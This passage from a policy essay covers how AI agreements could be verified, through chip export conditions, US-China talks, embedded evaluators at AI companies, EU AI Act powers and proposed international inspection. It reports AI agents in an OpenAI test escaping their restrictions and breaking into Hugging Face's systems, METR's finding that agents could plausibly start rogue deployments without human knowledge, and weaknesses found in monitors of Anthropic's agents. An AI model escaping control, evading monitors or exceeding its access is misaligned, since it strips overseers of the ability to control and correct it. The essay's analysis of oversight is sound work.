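The United States tried to deal with this through a new rule on 16 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, says the rule covers advanced chips and some of what foreign data centres do to provide remote access. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.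 Beijing threatened countermeasures.

A licence gives Washington a chance, before each sale, to demand reports or visits. Exempting American companies makes sense on this view, because American law already applies to them wherever they operate. The host government may play little part. If Malaysia let an American company open a data centre, Washington could, without asking Malaysia, order the company to hand over customer information, unless Malaysian law forbade the company to comply.

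### Monitoring as a condition of sale in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have accepted conditions because they want large numbers of chips and can't make them. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department said American companies would run the data centres. That November it allowed G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each import the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet what the department called rigorous security and reporting requirements.

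The announcement didn't specify these requirements, so it is hard to judge how much access the two states gave. The requirements could range from occasional reports to regular visits by American officials. An American operator on site may matter more than either, since its staff would see the machines every day. But the operator also earns money from the host, so it may be reluctant to report the host.

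The Gulf states consented before the chips arrived, and they have reason to maintain their consent because they will want the next generation of chips too. China gains less from buying the chips because it has its own chip industry, and it regards the United States as its main rival, so being monitored is riskier for it. The Gulf agreements are therefore a better guide to what Washington could ask of Malaysia or Brazil than to what it could ask of China.

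Export checks let the United States inspect chips it has sold abroad, but they give a buyer such as the United Arab Emirates no right to inspect American data centres. An agreement to limit AI would have to cover the United States too. Export checks give officials practice in tracing chips, but they don't show whether the United States would accept such checks on its own soil.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

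The first official American-Chinese talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, ended without concrete decisions or a joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Little else followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open a new government dialogue. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes a Chinese academic, Sun Chenghao, who thought the talks would go better if disputes over chip exports stayed in separate meetings. Separate meetings might improve the atmosphere, but Washington has also traded access to chips for access to their buyers.

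The two governments formalized the dialogue after their summit in Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Under these texts, the governments will exchange views on risks and benefits, with a further round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that they also agreed at the summit to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications.

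To run an AI incident channel, the US and China would each first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and would probably need technical staff to do this. Triolo suggested that one incident that could trigger a report is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country.

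In that case the victim might discover the intrusion without being told, and the channel would mainly speed up the explanation. If an accident stayed inside a laboratory, the channel would be the other side's only source of information about it. Each side would then have to rely on the other's report, as with an arms control data declaration that isn't checked by inspections.

Before the November meeting, Bessent said the dialogue's aims included preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice for testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Shared testing methods could help with verification later, because two governments that measure a model in the same way can at least compare results. But each government can share its methods without revealing its own models' scores.

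Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent then said that the two presidents had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* quotes broader wording from Xinhua, the official Chinese news agency, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

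Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they still have to decide which operations count as major. Vaynman and Volpe expected limits on the use of AI to be easier to observe than limits on code, but this limit is an exception. A satellite can record a missile launch but not whether an officer approved it or how long the officer considered it. An inspector would need to see command procedures and computer logs, which both militaries would be extremely reluctant to show each other.

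The two governments have announced no inspections and no access to each other's data centres, chips or AI companies. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He argued that cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details or date. They are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than a month before their trade truce expires.

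## Access to AI developers through company consent and national law

Outsiders can gain access to an AI developer if the company consents or if a state with legal power over the company orders it to let them in. Both routes are already in use, and neither requires an agreement between the United States and China. A developer's staff and internal records can also reveal what its unreleased models can do, which satellites and chip counts can't.

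### What companies give evaluators

In the usual arrangement, a company gives an outside evaluator access to a model for a limited time before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that evaluators received early versions of models, some with fewer safeguards, and selected results from the company's own tests. Some evaluators could also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI offers to pay evaluators, and says no payment depends on what they find.

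The contracts restrict what evaluators may publish. In the excerpts OpenAI released, its confidential information includes anything an evaluator creates or discovers by using an unreleased model. Evaluators must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews their work for confidentiality and accuracy, and several evaluators have published reports after such a review. But an evaluator who found something alarming in an unreleased model would need the company's permission to disclose it.

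Government institutes depend on consent too. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test models before release, but neither has the legal power to demand access to them. Leading developers promised such access at the British government's AI summit in November 2023, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet given it.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced models, had wider access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models, read the raw chains of thought, and see unpublished information about how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that AI agents in these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", one running without human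 knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

The companies had no right to approve that report, but they could redact their own unpublished information. Until they approved the use of such information, they could also withdraw without METR disclosing it, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR also acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

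### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, usually in its offices, with employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) argues that this is the only practical way to examine some risks. For example, an embedded evaluator can read the company's alerts and see who responds to them, which helps show whether the company would notice if its own AI agents misbehaved. An evaluator can't learn this by querying a model from outside.

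METR first tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about.

The second attempt followed an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they had planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators couldn't query the model involved. The investigators also had so much material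 that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Both companies also said that evaluators should control their own findings. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

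The companies' main worry was that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. They considered having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Chemical companies had the same fear about inspectors in the 1980s, but AI companies have more reason for it because the few people qualified to judge their methods are also best able to copy them.

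Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way of paying them. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies also run a joint business group. But an open letter from evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

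A stronger arrangement began on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six-member team has company hardware and office space. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three access tiers. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, evaluators in the middle tier have less access than METR but can publish without Anthropic's approval, while those in the bottom tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

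OpenAI announced its evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has the most detailed published terms. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months |
| Systems | Internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
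| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Employees on an approved list. Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| What the company can remove from a report | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
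| What the evaluator can say about removals | What kind of material is missing, and whether the removal was justified | How the removals affect its conclusions |

OpenAI's other three evaluators have narrower or vaguer roles. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Transluce, a research nonprofit, has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is closer to a contractor than an inspector because it will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

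Critics said this fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the company hasn't kept the promise. That seems right, because an employee can usually ask a colleague a question without telling management first.

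The restriction on interviews may do the most harm. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a month. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the system's logs. This protects the company from gossip and honest mistakes. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. That is better than silence, but readers would not learn what the engineer had said.

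Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and such fear would weaken interviews even if the company had acted properly.

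### What redaction does to a finding

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company can withhold while still allowing a critical report. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

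Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that removing the evidence made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the evidence was commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was warning about. This is a serious argument and a version of the trade-off between transparency and security. But it means the public has to take METR's word, and METR reported that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

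The assessment is separate from the embedded programme and began before it. Anthropic could redact any unpublished information from the assessment, a much broader right than the one described in October. METR's first reports under the October terms will therefore better show how much Anthropic is willing to let others see.

A foreign government would find a redacted report even less useful than the public does. Chinese officials have no reason to trust an American nonprofit invited in by an American company such as Anthropic. They might still learn something from a report that embarrassed the company, because nobody would expect the company to arrange that.

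### If the company ends the arrangement

A company can remove its evaluators by cancelling their accounts and taking back their laptops. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not a meaningful check because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will, METR's team is too small, and some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic has compared its programme to banking, where regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. But American bank examiners have a legal right to be there, so a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings.

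After a break in access, the evaluators' knowledge would quickly go out of date, because a developer may train a new model within months and what evaluators learned about the old one may not apply to it.

A company that ended the arrangement just before a critical report would mainly risk its reputation, because people would draw conclusions, as they do when a state turns inspectors away. The silent exits that METR allowed in its 2026 pilot would remove even this risk. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore treats the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to its agreement with OpenAI. Breaking a public promise might also lead to a legal case, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. The commission would have to show that the promise had misled customers about something they cared about.

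Contracts could make it harder for companies to withdraw from access agreements. A company could agree to give three months' notice before withdrawing, as members of the NPT must, and to let the evaluators publish a final report. Charnock and colleagues also want companies to give reasons whenever they deny a request, and want serious unresolved concerns to go first to the company's board and eventually to a government body. If the government had legal powers to act on these concerns, it could use them to support the evaluators.

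Gyges is right about authority but underrates the usefulness of voluntary access. The March pilot found weaknesses that Anthropic could fix because it had given evaluators access. Voluntary access works well for a company that wants to discover its own mistakes, but it can't be relied on to catch one that is hiding something, because the company decides how long the evaluators stay.

### The European Union's power to demand access

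The EU's AI Act replaces consent with a legal duty for any company that puts a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) on the EU market, wherever the company is located. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the company must also test it, reduce its dangers and report serious incidents. A company based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU to hold the documents and deal with regulators.

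Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office. (Models already on the market in early August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.) A case could go as follows:

1. **Request for information.** The Commission asks for documents, such as records of training and safety tests, and sets a deadline. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. A company that gives false or incomplete answers can be fined.
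2. **Evaluation.** If the documents don't settle whether the company is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. A warning from the Act's scientific panel can prompt this.
3. **Access.** For the evaluation, the Commission can demand access through an API, a connection that lets outside software query the model, or through other technical means. It can also demand the source code.
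4. **Measures.** The Commission can tell the company to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also require the company to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
5. **Fines.** A company that breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access or ignores a required measure risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

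These powers go well beyond any evaluator's contractual powers, because refusal is an offence. However, they allow demands for material but not entry to buildings. EU competition officials can search a company's European offices, but the Act's rules on general-purpose models include no similar power.

Access also depends on consent under the code of practice, which companies can voluntarily sign and use to show compliance with the Act. According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act but can propose its own way of doing so.

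### When everything is outside Europe

Suppose a company has its model on servers in Texas and its staff in California, and sells access to European customers over the internet. The European Commission asks for the source code, and the company refuses.

If a company in Texas withholds something the European Commission has requested, the Commission can't send anyone to fetch it. It can fine the company and collect the money from any European subsidiary or bank accounts. If the company has neither, the fine would be hard to collect, because American courts generally don't enforce foreign penalties. The Commission's strongest remaining option is to keep the company's model off the European market.

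How well this works depends on how much the European market is worth to the company. With a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. A company that earned €10 billion a year in Europe would probably grant extensive access to stay there, but one that earned €500 million might leave, particularly if it thought its source code would leak. The EU is using access to its customers as leverage, much as the United States uses access to chips.

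Testing through an API is easier, because an expert in Brussels can query a model in Texas. But the company controls which model the expert reaches, and it could supply a safer version than the one its own staff use. The expert would need evidence from the data centre, such as the hashes described earlier, to prove that the two were the same.

The Act's biggest gap is models that a company never sells. It mostly doesn't cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, or models used only for internal work, and it excludes military and national security uses. Yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, and METR's risk report was entirely about AI used inside companies. Once a model is on sale, its developer must also consider risks that arise from its development, so the Commission can ask some questions about earlier stages. A government that wanted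 to build a dangerous model in secret could avoid those questions by not selling it in Europe.

The American government could also obstruct access. Under its export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export, so Washington could forbid even a willing company to hand over certain code. It could retaliate as well. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. The Commission would have to weigh that threat before pursuing a case to the end, and an American company that wanted to refuse access would have reason to ask its government for help.

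### Illinois and the White House

American authorities have far more power over American developers, whose offices and staff are within their jurisdiction, but they have used little of it to require access. Illinois comes closest to doing so. According to Charnock and colleagues, the state's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire a third party each year to independently audit their compliance with the law.

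The White House Accord on Super Intelligence addresses some of the same issues. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed it on 29 September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to monitor their systems' abilities and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The one-page accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

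| | EU AI Act | Illinois's SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | The Commission | The company | The company |
| What the examiner checks | Compliance with the Act, and systemic risks | Compliance with the law's own requirements | Safety practices, with no set method |
| If the company refuses | Fines and loss of the market | It breaks state law | It breaks a promise that Trump calls "morally binding" |

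Illinois requires the audit but leaves the company to choose and pay the auditor, as companies do with their accountants. Accountants have professional standards and can lose their licences, while AI auditors are still working out what an audit should include. A company can also write a framework so vague that an auditor might find full compliance and tell the public very little.

The federal government could take away even the access that state laws provide. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation. Congress could also override them.

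The accord has had some effect. Anthropic mentioned it when it announced METR's access, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said its own assessments support its commitments under the accord. But the accord also gave OpenAI an easier standard than the one Altman had set on 12 September, because a company can satisfy the accord with one evaluator who sees very little.

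Other laws may give outsiders more access to the companies. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and 80 incidents that the state alleges showed a loss of control, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the industry. A court can order a company to hand over internal messages, which is more than any of OpenAI's evaluators can read. But lawsuits take years and concern what has already gone wrong. An American court or agency that gained access would also have no duty to share what it found with China or anyone else.

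### An international agency with inspectors

Several writers have proposed an agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) would begin with national rules. Developers would notify their governments before a large training run, assess its risks and allow independent tests. Owners of large data centres would report how the chips were used, and regulators might eventually inspect them. An international agency would then align and monitor these national systems. It would start with shared tests among government institutes and only later try its own audits of data centres.

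One argument for the agency is that it would have few companies to inspect. Belfield expects that governments could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies in the world. He notes that each of the sensitive goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Another argument is that a host would accept international staff more easily than a rival's officials.

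The comparison with the IAEA is awkward because the IAEA's compulsory inspections apply only to countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China, where the most advanced developers are, and both are nuclear powers used to being exempt.

Each government could also block the agency in familiar ways, by refusing to join, rejecting inspectors, delaying visas or declaring a laboratory to be a military site. In the United States, inspectors might need a warrant to enter a company's premises without its consent, as they would at a chemical plant. Staffing would be a problem even with willing hosts. The agency would need people who understand the newest training methods, but most of them work for the companies or hope to, and each government would suspect some of them of spying.

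Belfield's plan also assumes that AI progress will keep depending on enormous amounts of computing power. He acknowledges that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed that.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify countries instead of companies. Each state would regulate and inspect its own firms, and the body would check that the state had adequate rules and enforced them. Countries without a certificate would lose trade in AI products or in the parts needed to make them. In Belfield's version, a state could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation.

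Aviation already works this way. The UN's civil aviation agency audits how governments supervise their airlines and doesn't inspect the airlines themselves. The United States also assesses other governments' supervision. It downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding flights to American cities, and restored it in September 2023 after Mexico improved its oversight. The downgrade gave Mexico a strong reason to fix the problem without requiring it to admit foreign police or give up control of its airlines.

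Certification is the easiest form of inspection for a host to accept because a company's secrets stay with its own government, which can probably get them anyway. Foreigners see laws, budgets, inspection records and perhaps a few visits in progress. National inspectors can also get a warrant or fine a company that refuses entry, which an international team has no legal power to do.

The weakness of relying on national law is that other countries have to trust the host's regulator. American officials left part of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing, and most other countries accepted their judgement. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The system failed without anyone running a secret programme, because the regulator had grown too close to an important national company. The same could easily happen with AI.

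Certification is much better at controlling companies than at controlling states, and it hardly helps if the government itself is cheating. Suppose that honest national inspectors would find 80 percent of violations. If their government passes on half of what they find, other countries learn of 40 percent. If the violation is a secret state project, the government will keep its inspectors away or order them to say nothing, and other countries will learn nothing through the regulator.

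The nuclear system deals with this by having the IAEA test each state's accounts against the agency's own measurements. Brazil and Argentina have gone further since the early 1990s by inspecting each other's plants through a joint agency, while the IAEA still sends its own inspectors. An AI version could let foreign inspectors join some randomly chosen national visits. The host would then again have to decide whom to admit and what to keep hidden, but less often.

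Certification also saves less work in AI than in aviation. Auditing governments makes sense when there are thousands of airlines, but an agency could inspect five to ten AI companies directly. Still, governments are more likely to agree to certification than to direct inspection.

The penalty works best against countries that depend on imported chips, such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, and would be much weaker against the United States and China. If either of those two refused to let others examine how it supervises its own developers, the agency could withdraw that country's certificate, but the other members would have to decide whether they could accept the consequences of acting on the withdrawal.
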